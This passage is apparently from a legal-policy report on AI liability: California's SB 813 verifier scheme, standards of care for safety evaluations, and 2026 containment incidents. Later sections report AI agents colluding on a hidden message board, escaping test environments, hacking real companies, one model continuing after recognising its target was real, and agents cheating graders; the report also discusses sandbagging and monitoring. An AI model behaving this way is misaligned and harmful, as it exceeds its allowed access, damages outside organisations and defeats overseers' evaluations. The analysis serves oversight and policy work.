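Cybersecurity law has the nearest model for a safe harbour from negligence claims. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies a defence to claims that poor security led to a data breach, if they maintain a written programme that reasonably conforms to a recognised framework. Recognised frameworks include NIST's cybersecurity framework, which draws on decades of experience with break-ins. A legislature therefore has more reason to trust it than a framework for preventing critical harms that have never happened.

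### How SB 813 lost its liability shield

California considered all three weights while drafting SB 813. Under the March 2025 version, the Attorney General would designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models and applications. Certification would provide a safe harbour, giving a complete defence to claims for injury or property damage except in cases of intentional misconduct.

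The liability shield also covered companies that used certified products. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gives the example of a company that puts certified driving software in its vehicles, notices serious safety problems and sends the vehicles onto public streets anyway. If one of them killed a pedestrian, the family could not recover damages from either the company or the software's developer. The committee thought this would encourage businesses not to look for dangers in certified products, since finding them could only hurt the business.

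In April 2025, the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that would protect only developers. According to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a plaintiff could overcome it by introducing "admissible evidence the court finds contrary to the presumption". This wording suggests the weaker kind of presumption. If courts had read it that way, the amendment would have given up nearly all the protection the first version offered.

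The Senate Appropriations Committee then held the bill in May 2025, and McNerney amended it again the following January, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). The provisions listed in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) no longer included the presumption, although the fiscal note still described it. The new version proposed a state commission on AI standards that would write a minimum standard for legal compliance and an advanced one for companies that went well beyond it, both by June 2026.

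In July, an Assembly committee added a clause about the effect of an audit in court. Amendments in August removed the commission and both tiers of standards. The Assembly passed the amended bill by 67 votes to 6, and Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026.

The final text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) does not require any developer to hire a verifier or undergo an audit, and failing to follow a standard under the law does not by itself create liability. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that "an audit has been performed" to an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

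The clause refers to performing an audit, not passing one, so both sides could use it. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026), a law-firm briefing, calls the clause's meaning unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. Courts could probably have done so without the clause, since the Consumer Attorneys of California told senators in 2025 that courts already consider whether a defendant complied with industry standards. The clause mostly confirms the approach that Hurwitz and Lu found in earlier technology cases.

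### Designating and removing verifiers

SB 813 calls its verifiers independent verification organisations. California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish what they must submit, the criteria for designating them and the procedures for suspending or removing them. Applicants will have to describe their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The verifiers therefore supply much of the technical content, and the agency decides which organisations are competent to supply it.

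The criteria must address verifiers' independence. A verifier may take payment from the company it assesses, but only at reasonable market rates and not on terms that depend on the result. It must not rely on that company for its operations or management, and it must be free to reach its own conclusions.

A companion law, AB 1405, covers AI auditors more broadly. From January 2029, anyone who audits a company's controls for compliance with California AI law must register with the state. According to Mondaq, auditors may not review their own earlier work, and may not assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, was responsible at the client for the subject of the audit. They must keep their reports for at least ten years.

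When the agency writes the procedures for removing verifiers, it must consider poor adherence to standards, misleading statements, conflicts of interest, missing records, cybersecurity lapses and any conduct that casts doubt on a verifier's competence or integrity. The 2025 draft would also have let the Attorney General remove a verifier if technology had made its methods obsolete, or if a model it had certified caused significant harm. The final law includes neither ground, though the agency could still argue that obsolete methods are a sign of incompetence. The final law also sets no term for a verifier's designation, which the draft limited to three years.

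Newsom soon brought the deadline for the verifier criteria forward to 1 May 2027 in State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which refers to AI agents that had worked to defeat companies' security protocols. The order also asked for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on whether verifiers should work on site at frontier developers, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). Hadfield is one of four experts advising on those recommendations, as Newsroom America's *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026) reports. If the Legislature adopted on-site verification, the voluntary scheme would be much closer to the one she and Clark proposed.

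### Verifier-shopping

If developers can choose their verifier, they may choose a lenient one. The California Senate Judiciary Committee warned that verifiers competing for business would lower their standards to attract clients. Banning success fees removes only the most direct incentive to be lenient, because a verifier that charges the same fee for every result still wants the client to return the next year.

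Credit-rating agencies faced a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis. The banks that issued mortgage securities paid for the ratings, and many top-rated securities failed.

Supporters of regulatory markets reply that the government should judge verifiers by their results and withdraw the licences of those that do badly. The Ohio Legislature's *H. B. No. 628*, a bill meant to make this possible, would require applicants to propose measurable outcomes, with baselines, targets and data sources. Judging verifiers by results could work for frequent harms, such as chatbots giving dangerous advice to children, but it would work badly for mass-casualty attacks, which are too rare to show whether a verifier is careless or excellent.

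Regulators could instead test the verifiers by giving each one a model or a set of records with a known flaw and seeing which ones find it. They could also compare how often verifiers pass their clients, but SB 813 doesn't require verifiers to report this. The 2025 draft would have required them to report the combined results of their assessments. The final law requires only summaries of their methods and any changes in governance, funding or the original application, so the annual reports might not show legislators that a verifier had never failed a client.

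Changing who pays would deal with the conflict more directly. In a June 2026 policy proposal quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic suggests government or pooled funding so that evaluators don't depend financially on any one developer. The state could also assign a verifier to each developer. That would largely end verifier-shopping, but it would also end most of the competition that is supposed to make private oversight better than oversight by a government agency.

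### Capture

Companies can influence verifiers without choosing or paying them. SB 813 requires the agency to convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers' knowledge is useful, but they also have an incentive to favor criteria that their employers already meet. The groups must also include AI safety experts, though the law doesn't specify how many.

Future verifiers have their own interests. Fathom told the California Senate Judiciary Committee in 2025 that only a handful of organisations were likely to qualify for designation, and that it was one of them. Consumer and child-advocacy groups doubted that any existing American organisation other than Fathom could meet the requirements. Fathom may sincerely believe in a policy that would also bring it clients, but lawmakers had good reason to be wary of its advice about how much legal protection those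 clients should get.

TechNet, a trade association whose members include large technology companies, complained that the 2025 draft gave industry too little say and could produce overly academic criteria that ignored companies' internal testing.

The usual reply is that government agencies can be captured too, and that several competing verifiers are harder to control than one agency. That argument depends on there being several verifiers, and the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups described the AI auditing industry as "virtually non-existent". In a field that small, a 12-month gap between working for a developer and auditing it may not make the auditor much more independent. Publishing the criteria, the methods and the names of the people who wrote them would help outsiders see whose interests prevailed.

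### Premature immunity

Fernhill's case illustrates the objection to a safe harbour. If a court would find it careless to skip the review and causation could be proved, Fernhill's expected liability without the review is 1 percent of $500 million, or $5 million, so it makes sense to spend $2 million on the review. With a safe harbour, its expected liability is zero whether or not it does the review. Fernhill will then pay for the review only if the verifier requires it, and this verifier has missed the problem.

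The value of a safe harbour therefore depends on its criteria. If the verifier knows which precautions matter and checks them all, exempting companies that pass does little harm and gives them certainty. Nobody has shown that verifiers can do this for frontier models. Coalition groups opposing the 2025 draft also argued that a developer would have kept its immunity even while the state was removing its verifier's designation.

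Fathom acknowledges a tension between giving companies clarity and letting injured people have their cases heard in court. The strongest reply to critics of immunity is that a voluntary scheme needs an incentive. In January 2026, after the presumption had been removed, TechNet said the bill lacked clear incentives. If an audit under the final law reduced Fernhill's chance of losing a $5 million lawsuit by five percentage points, the expected saving would be $250,000, which might not cover the auditor's fee. An audit could also uncover a problem and create a written record of it that future plaintiffs could use.

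Customers and investors may value an audit enough to make up the difference. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that audits could build trust but work best against a defined set of expectations, which California hasn't yet written.

For frontier developers, a legal requirement to undergo audits would be better than immunity. There are few of these developers, they can afford audits, and a mandate would not affect injured people's rights. Illinois legislators passed a bill in 2026 requiring annual audits of large frontier developers, and California now requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots (Mondaq, *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*, 2026). An audit should count only as evidence until verifiers have a record of finding serious problems. After that, a rebuttable presumption would make sense, limited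 to the risks the verifier examined.

### A workable update procedure

Somebody must be responsible for updating the standard, whoever writes it. SB 813 requires the agency to review its criteria "regularly" so that they reflect new laws, technology and good practice. A workable procedure would be more specific about what starts a review, how often reviews must happen, who decides and when changes take effect.

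The trigger for updating the standard should be an event that outsiders can recognise, such as a serious incident at any developer. Another is evidence that a required test has stopped working, for example because every new model gets a perfect score or can detect that it is being tested. Verifiers and independent researchers should be able to submit such evidence and get a written answer by a fixed date.

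Scheduled reviews catch gradual changes that no single event reveals. An earlier draft of SB 813 required a review at least once a year. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replaced this with "regularly" so that the proposed commission would not be constantly reviewing its documents as they multiplied. The concern was reasonable, but "regularly" sets no date by which a review is overdue. Different intervals for different subjects would be more practical, perhaps six months for testing methods and three years for rules on conflicts of interest. If the agency missed a review, audits against the outdated criteria could stop counting in a developer's favour until the agency completed it.

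The procedure should also name who has the power to adopt the final standard. Working groups and verifiers can propose changes, but the agency should decide which to adopt and publish its reasons. The California Chamber of Commerce asked whether the commission's standards would go through the state's ordinary rulemaking process, with public comment and court review. That process protects companies from arbitrary demands but can take many months. After a serious incident, the agency could issue a temporary version that expires after 180 days and take comments while it is in force.

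Finally, companies need time to conform when the standard changes. Ohio's cybersecurity law gives them a year after a recognised framework is revised, which is too long for tests of frontier models. Each version of the standard should also have a date, so that a court can tell which one applied when a developer made its decision. The June 2026 draft of SB 813 required dates of adoption and revision, but the final law does not.

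Suppose Fernhill's accident in January led the agency to add a containment review to its criteria on 1 April. New models might have to meet the new requirement from 1 July and existing ones from 1 October. A competitor that released a model in May could still rely on an audit under the old criteria, but it would have to explain to a jury why it had ignored a precaution that the state had published a month earlier.

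## What reasonable care in a safety evaluation involves

To judge a developer's testing, a court or verifier needs something to compare it with. Published guidance now covers most of what a careful safety evaluation involves, but it includes few numbers and little about how to contain a model during a test. OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers had containment accidents during tests in 2026.

### The published guidance

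The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is the fullest text on careful safety evaluation. It is voluntary and has an appendix on evaluations. Georgetown's CSET reads its safety chapter as a minimum standard of practice that may shape expectations outside Europe. An expert witness could cite the code in an American court, though the court would not have to follow it.

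American guidance is less settled. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is a second draft. *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, from the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, still listed it as in consultation late that year. CAISI, NIST's centre for testing AI models, has since drafted guidance on automated benchmarks, which are sets of test questions that software runs and scores. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments on the draft until 31 March 2026, says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

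NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI testing bodies, published a best-practice document in July. The document does not cover evaluations of AI agents or attacks on a model's safeguards, and it refers readers to other documents for agent evaluations.

STREAM, a standard researchers published in 2025, covers what a report on a chemical or biological evaluation should disclose. The Frontier Model Forum's reports on its members' practices are better evidence of industry custom than of independent opinion.

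The American and European texts agree on the aims. An evaluation should measure what its authors claim it measures, and another team should be able to repeat it.

### Eight steps for one evaluation

Suppose Fernhill, the developer from the earlier examples, is testing whether its next model could help criminals shut down a regional power grid. The table gives a possible standard of care for that test, along with any figures the European code provides.

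| Step | What Fernhill should do | Figure in the EU code |
|---|---|---|
| State the harm | Describe the attackers, the target and the damage | None |
| Draw out the model's full ability | Give it tools and help that match the attackers' | None |
| Test with and without safeguards | Run the same tasks on both versions | None |
| Contain the test | Check the isolation, watch the runs live and name someone who can stop them | None |
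| Run enough trials | Work out the number of runs from the failure rate it needs to rule out | None |
| Keep records | Save every run, the settings and the scoring method | At least five random samples per evaluation |
| Get an outside check | Give independent testers enough access and time | At least 20 business days for most tests |
| Decide what stops release | Write down the result before the first run | No pass mark |

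The risk scenario comes first because it determines which tests are relevant. If the scenario is a long attack on a grid operator, a written quiz on computer security would show little about whether the model could carry it out. The European Commission's code requires developers to write scenarios for each serious risk, but lets them decide how many to write and in how much detail.

Fernhill also has to decide how capable its imaginary criminals are. It could borrow the definition of a typical non-state attacker from the code's security provisions, which describe the equivalent of about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation, starting with no access to the target.

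Testers then try to draw out everything the model can do, which is called elicitation. The code requires them to use state-of-the-art methods and to match the skills of likely attackers and the tools customers will have. They must also reduce the risk that the model deliberately performs badly because it detects a test.

The number of attempts can greatly change the result. A model that succeeds in 10 percent of single attempts will succeed at least once in five about 41 percent of the time, if the attempts are independent. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' disclosures with this part of the code. It records practices such as flexible limits on how much text a model may generate in cyber tests, and results based on five attempts in some weapons tests. The code doesn't set a number of attempts, but five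 would be too few here because Fernhill's criminals have months to keep trying.

### Safeguards and containment

Fernhill should test a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible, as well as the version it plans to release. Testing the version with few safeguards shows what criminals could do if they stole the model or got around its protections. If that version can't complete even the early stages of the attack, Fernhill doesn't need to rely much on its filters. If it can complete the whole attack, the decision to release depends almost entirely on the filters, so Fernhill has to test them much more thoroughly. The European Commission's code similarly requires more thorough testing of safeguards, including by people trying to defeat them, the more a developer relies on them.

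Removing the safeguards also makes the test more dangerous, especially if the model can use software tools. The code recommends sandboxes, which are isolated computer environments, but lists them among its measures against insider threats. Their stated purpose is to stop a model from copying itself out of the company. The code contains much less about protecting other companies from a model under test. NAAIMES also left out of its document how to configure sandboxes.

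A better standard would require Fernhill to try to reach the internet from inside the test environment before the first run, use several independent barriers, and have software or staff watch the runs as they happen. A monitor that only reads the model's output doesn't affect the measurement unless someone has to stop the run, so Fernhill can remove the safeguards and still monitor the runs.

### How many trials are enough

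Suppose testers attack Fernhill's safeguards in n independent runs and the safeguards never fail. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of such a clean result would be:

(1 − p)^n

The 95 percent upper bound is the failure rate at which the chance of seeing n runs without a failure falls to 5 percent. It is roughly 3 divided by n. After 300 clean runs, the bound is about 1 percent, so Fernhill can fairly say that its safeguards probably fail less than once in 100 attacks of this kind. To lower the bound to 1 in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 clean runs.

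If the safeguards failed once in 300 runs, the bound would rise to about 1.6 percent. Fernhill would need about 473 runs with only one failure to bring the bound back to 1 percent.

Whether a 1 percent safeguard failure rate is good enough depends on how often people will attack the model. If criminals made 100,000 attempts, about 1,000 would succeed. If the safeguards failed only once in 10,000 attempts, about ten would.

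Assuming each run costs $50, 300 runs cost $15,000 and 30,000 cost $1.5 million. Under the Hand test, the larger experiment would be worth the money if it lowered the chance of a $500 million loss by 0.3 percentage points.

The European Commission's code calls for "large enough sample sizes" and attention to statistical power, the chance that a test will detect a real effect. It doesn't set a minimum sample size. A single minimum would be hard to justify for every risk, but the code could require developers to publish the failure rate their test could rule out.

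### Why runs are not independent

The calculation assumes that each run is a fresh, unrelated trial. Fernhill is more likely to write, say, ten attacks and run each of them 30 times. If the safeguards stop an attack once, they will probably stop it again, so 30 repeats provide less evidence than 30 different attacks. A common approximation is:

effective number of runs = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of repeats of each attack, and r measures how similar their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If r is 0.2, Fernhill's 300 runs count as about 44 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1 percent to about 7 percent. If repeats always give the same result, Fernhill effectively has only ten trials, and the bound is 26 percent. These figures are rough because statisticians mainly use the formula for averages.

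NIST's *New Report* introduces a statistical method that can help with part of the problem by estimating how difficult each test question is. Testers can then separate differences between questions from other sources of variation. NIST tried the method on 22 models and three popular benchmarks.

No statistical method can account for an attack that nobody thought of. Testers try a sample of attacks, but criminals search for one that works and then share it. A safeguard that fails against one attack in 10,000 may therefore fail every time once that attack is public.

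### Records and outside checks

The European Commission's code requires developers to report how they ran and scored each evaluation, how they drew out the model's abilities, and, where applicable, how its results compare with people's. STREAM covers much of the same information for chemical and biological tests. The code also requires developers to give the EU's AI Office at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation, and more if the office asks.

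Five samples help a reader understand a test but are unlikely to reveal a rare problem. If something goes wrong in 1 percent of runs, five random samples have only about a 5 percent chance of including an example. Fernhill should therefore keep all its transcripts and let auditors choose which to read. It does not need to publish them, since detailed records of a cyberattack could help criminals.

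The code requires developers to use independent evaluators unless the new model is no riskier than one already assessed, or a proper search fails to find anyone qualified. A developer that can't find an evaluator must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model is safe enough. Under the code, 20 business days is enough for most evaluations, internal or external, but in practice outside evaluators have sometimes had less than a week before release. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares developers' arrangements with this part of the code, and the comparison could help a court work out what is customary.

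### Deciding what stops release

Developers following the code must define measurable levels of risk in advance and may go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable. They must include a safety margin, partly because testers may have missed some of a model's abilities. But developers choose both the levels and the margin. If Fernhill thought a model became too dangerous at a 10 percent success rate, it might decide to act at 5 percent.

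Fernhill should also decide in advance how many times it may repeat a test. Suppose it will release the model only after a batch of 300 runs without a safeguard failure. If the true failure rate is 1 percent, a single batch has about a 5 percent chance of passing. If Fernhill can run up to ten batches, the chance that at least one passes is about 40 percent. It should therefore report every batch. After fixing a fault, it should test the new safeguards with new attacks.

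### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running cybersecurity evaluations with reduced safeguards, mainly on a research model that it didn't intend to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were supposed to work separately found ways to communicate, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for answers to their test. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July and disclosed it the next day.

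Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices examining the agents' behaviour for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July. The agents took less than four hours to develop a way of cheating that worked on every task in the evaluation.

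The incident also shows how runs can stop being independent. Once agents could share discoveries, they could all use a weakness that one of them found. Counting all 1,200 agents would therefore greatly overstate the number of separate trials.

The evaluation was also a poor measure of what OpenAI wanted to know. Its scoring system didn't check whether an agent had reached the answer by the intended method, so a correct answer didn't prove that the model had the skill being tested. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A careful test should give a model an acceptable way to report that it is stuck.

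### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six runs, its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. By the time of the report, Anthropic had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the incidents.

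The evaluations ran in an environment belonging to Irregular, an outside company that tests models for Anthropic. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, machines that should have been offline had internet access. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet connection, so they treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise. Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that its target was real. A newer research model stopped when it realised this, but it had already broken into a company's application.

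Six of the 141,006 runs were affected, or about one in 23,500. If each run had independently carried that risk, a 300-run test would have had a 1.3 percent chance of including an affected run. But four of the six came from one evaluation, whose fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Checking each test environment would have prevented more harm than adding runs.

Meta and Google also disclosed similar cases.

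### What was foreseeable

Before 2026, a developer could have known that a capable model might try to leave a test environment. In July 2025, the European Commission's code listed offensive cyber skills, evading human oversight and "colluding" with other AI systems as possible sources of serious risk. That probably made the general danger foreseeable, even if nobody expected hundreds of agents to organise themselves. On Planned Obsolescence, Cotra, one of the investigators, calls the incident a major warning shot and describes what surprised her. Her surprise supports OpenAI's case that the scale of the attack was hard to foresee, but negligence law requires only that the general kind of harm be foreseeable.

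OpenAI's position weakened as warnings accumulated. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert and responders traced the activity to a cyber evaluation, but on-call staff advised them that they didn't need to stop the run, according to OpenAI's technical report. After an outage on 4 July, responders found that agents had taken over an internal service. They removed the agents' access, made some repairs and let cyber evaluations resume on 7 July. The leaders handling the problem didn't know about the message board or understand its significance.

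A court would probably treat OpenAI as knowing what its employees knew. The court could find that OpenAI took reasonable care when it first designed the tests but not when it let them continue after 27 June. The repairs in early July count in OpenAI's favour, though they also show that it knew its barriers had failed. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

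The outside investigation doesn't settle this question. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. The warnings of May and June fell outside that period, so the public account of them comes mainly from OpenAI. METR wants future investigations to cover root causes and whether a developer's planned fixes would work. It accepts that such investigations could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

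Anthropic's failure was less novel, since companies have long known that someone can leave a network connection open by mistake. Anthropic points out that its models used an open path, whereas OpenAI's exploited an unknown flaw. It considers its own case closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's alignment with human aims. That is a fair point about the models, but it could hurt Anthropic in a negligence case, because an open connection is much easier to find and close than an unknown flaw.

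### What containment would have cost

Some precautions would have cost little. Anthropic says it and Irregular could have checked all the routes to the internet before testing, monitored the runs live and reviewed the logs more thoroughly. It also thinks its models probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if their instructions had clearly listed which systems were in scope. Suppose checking the connections cost $50,000 and a breach would cost other companies $5 million. The check would be worth its cost if it lowered the chance of a breach by at least one percentage point.

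The easiest precaution for OpenAI was to stop the evaluation after the June alert until someone had worked out what was happening. This would have delayed testing of a model that it didn't plan to release. Better isolation was more expensive. OpenAI gives no figure for its new controls but says they required substantial engineering work and caused significant cost and delay to its research.

Monitoring falls somewhere in between. OpenAI already used software to check the written reasoning of models in many training runs and in most of its employees' use of coding agents, but it didn't run those monitors on the evaluations involved in the incident. It says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI improved the monitors' ability to spot this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, which weakens this as evidence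 of carelessness. A court would need to know what the July version would have caught.

OpenAI also found that its standard product instructions and software could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same evaluation. Using them in every test would have been safer but could have hidden what the model was capable of. A developer can defend leaving them out of a capability test if it strengthens containment to compensate.

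Skipping dangerous evaluations altogether would also be risky, because the company might then release a model without knowing what the model can do. Reasonable care might instead mean starting with fewer agents and shorter runs and expanding the test only if the barriers hold.

### An industry-wide lapse

Under *The T.J. Hooper*, similar mistakes by other leading developers would be a weak excuse. OpenAI's use of monitors elsewhere would also make it hard to argue that monitoring was impractical.

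Developers have a better argument if no one could have contained the agent. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI labs using current systems can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. Reasonable care doesn't require a guarantee, but the more likely the barriers are to fail, the stronger the case for monitoring the test and stopping it quickly, and for postponing the riskiest tests.

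SB 1047 would have given the Attorney General some grounds to act, because its shutdown and protocol duties applied before training began. A court might also have decided that a poorly contained test wasn't a "reasonable evaluation", which the bill exempted from its pre-release assessment. The 72-hour reporting rule would have helped less, since OpenAI could have argued in June that nothing had demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

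After these disclosures, a developer that ran a powerful cyber agent in an unchecked, unmonitored environment could hardly claim that it had no warning. *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, a briefing by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, says that two disclosures in nine days show that the risk is "no longer hypothetical", though they don't establish an industry pattern.

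### What the developers changed

OpenAI shut down the research model that had driven the attack and restricted access to its weights. It also paused one kind of training on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested new safeguards. OpenAI says it now requires monitoring of models' reasoning in all training and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It is also training models to stop safely when a task is broken or impossible.

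For the most serious alerts, OpenAI's staff must pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. The company's technical report also sets a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes of the monitors flagging a problem, so an hour could pass before anyone stops a run. Even so, the published guidance lacks specific rules like this one. An auditor could check whether OpenAI followed it, and a court could ask why another developer had nothing similar.

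Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began its review and first found signs of a problem. It has promised more continuous monitoring and stricter checks on the companies that build its tests, and was discussing an independent review with METR. Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. That is sensible when a company works with outside testers, because each side can assume that the other has checked the network. A contract between Fernhill and its evaluator should name the person who confirms that the test environment is offline, and bar both sides from starting until that person has signed.

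## Whether the science of evaluation is mature enough

A developer can contain its tests, run enough trials and keep every record, and still not know whether its model is safe to release. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, raised this problem with SB 1047 in a letter to Senator Wiener dated 7 August 2024 (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She supported AI regulation in principle and liked the bill's whistleblower protections, but she called the science of AI safety "still in its infancy" and asked California to put the bill aside for further study.

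### Three parts of the objection

Lofgren wrote that a developer could not yet use any standardised evaluation to determine with confidence whether a system could cause a critical harm, and that the bill attached liability to guidance nobody had written. On this view, a developer could work hard to comply and have no way to know whether it had succeeded.

Two further arguments build on hers, although she made neither. The first is that early duties lock in poor methods. If SB 1047 had taken effect, developers would have written their protocols around the tests of 2024, and auditors would have learned to check for those tests. A company that later replaced one with a better test would have had to explain to a jury why it had abandoned an industry practice. Detailed rules carry more of this risk, but an open duty carries some too if courts compare each developer with its competitors.

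The other argument is that when qualified witnesses disagree as widely as they might over Fernhill's containment review, jurors have little basis for deciding between them except which one seems more believable.

The three problems have different remedies. Better research could fix the validity problem, and regular revision could prevent lock-in. Courts could manage if the law gave them narrower questions to decide. In much of the 2024 debate, people treated the three as one complaint about vagueness, which made that complaint hard to answer.

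### Wiener's reply

Wiener (2024) replied four days later in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*. He conceded that NIST had not issued final guidance, but pointed to its detailed draft on misuse of powerful models and to the testing commitments that large developers had made to the White House and at the Seoul summit. He argued that the public should not have to rely on unenforceable promises, and that the bill's main purpose was to make companies run the evaluations they had already promised.

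He also answered the lock-in argument by pointing out that the bill referred to NIST standards and industry best practices without fixing their content, so its requirements could change with the field. He wrote that if legislators waited until standards were completely clear, they would never pass anything.

The two also disagreed about the danger. Lofgren saw little scientific evidence that advanced models would lead to mass casualties, but ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation. Wiener cited press reports that models were approaching a dangerous level of skill in biology. One expert who had tested a model intensively said such tools had gone from "absolute crap" to "quite good" in a year. That is an informed impression, but it doesn't measure how much a model would help someone do laboratory work. Researchers tried to measure that a year later.

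### What the bill required that August

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) dates one version of the bill to 3 July and the next to 19 August. Both letters were written while the July version was current. That version built on amendments that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had set out in June, and neither letter describes it quite accurately.

Lofgren wrote that firms had to "adhere" to voluntary guidance. Earlier drafts did require this, but the June amendments required developers only to "consider" it. The mistake was common. Even after the August changes, THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) described adherence to NIST safety standards as an element of reasonable care.

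Her main point was stronger than her description of the guidance. Under the June amendments, a developer's protocol had to identify "specific tests and test results" sufficient for reasonable assurance that neither the model nor modified copies of it posed an unreasonable risk. So the developer had to name in advance a result that would show its model was safe enough, and in 2024 nobody could say what that result was for a biological or cyber risk.

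Wiener called the requirements "modest and straightforward" and summarized them as testing for catastrophic capabilities and taking reasonable steps to mitigate any found. His summary left out the demand for assurance and the ban on release.

His evidence that standards existed was also weak. The NIST text was only a draft, and the Seoul commitments showed that developers accepted the idea of testing but not that anyone knew what counted as a good result.

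Wiener was right that the shutdown requirement applied only to copies of a model that the developer controlled. This answered Lofgren's fear that mandatory "kill switches" would destroy the businesses that grow up around openly released models, though the issue had little to do with testing.

The Assembly committee's amendments made some allowance for immature science, although the bill required assurance elsewhere. They directed the proposed Frontier Model Division to draft jury instructions, and one of the factors was how carefully a developer had measured its model's risks "insofar as reasonably possible given the state-of-the-art".

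The August amendments resolved most of that tension. The final text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), required the protocol to identify a testing procedure that took reasonable care to evaluate the risk, and no longer required it to name sufficient test results. This met much of Lofgren's objection to the testing duty but did not change the release ban, which stayed in the bill. Lofgren welcomed the veto in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) and repeated that any framework for AI risk should rest on empirical data.

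### Tests that run out of room

Two years of work on evaluations have produced much more data. They have also shown how the measurements fail.

METR, the evaluator that helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs the model on the same set. The model's *time horizon* is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find a model's limit, testers need tasks that it fails, and METR has too few that are long enough.

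A second problem is that results can depend on how evaluators score cheating. In June 2026, METR's estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated, for instance by exploiting a weakness in the scoring instead of doing the work. The estimate is lower if those attempts count as failures and higher if they count as successes. METR did not regard the figures as robust.

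The highest value is about 24 times the lowest, a difference of between four and five doublings. If time horizons double every four months, the choice of scoring rule can change the result by as much as about a year and a half of progress would. If Fernhill's framework required stronger protection for any model with a horizon above 40 hours, its model would be well below that threshold under one scoring rule and well above it under the others.

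The right rule depends partly on what Fernhill wants to know, so no statistical technique can settle the choice. Someone who wants to know whether a model can finish honest engineering work might count cheating as failure, but a model that is good at finding flaws in its test environment should alarm anyone worried about sabotage or cyberattacks. A careful developer would choose the rule before the first run, report the results under the alternatives, and act on the highest value it could not rule out.

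### Faulty answer keys

A test can also mark correct work as wrong. AI developers competed for years on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, to show their models' coding skill. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4 percent of them, about 82, had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. Those make up more than 16 percent of the whole benchmark, so a model that solved every problem correctly might have scored below 84 percent.

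OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which raises scores rather than lowering them. A developer could not tell whether a score of 80 percent overstated or understated a model's ability.

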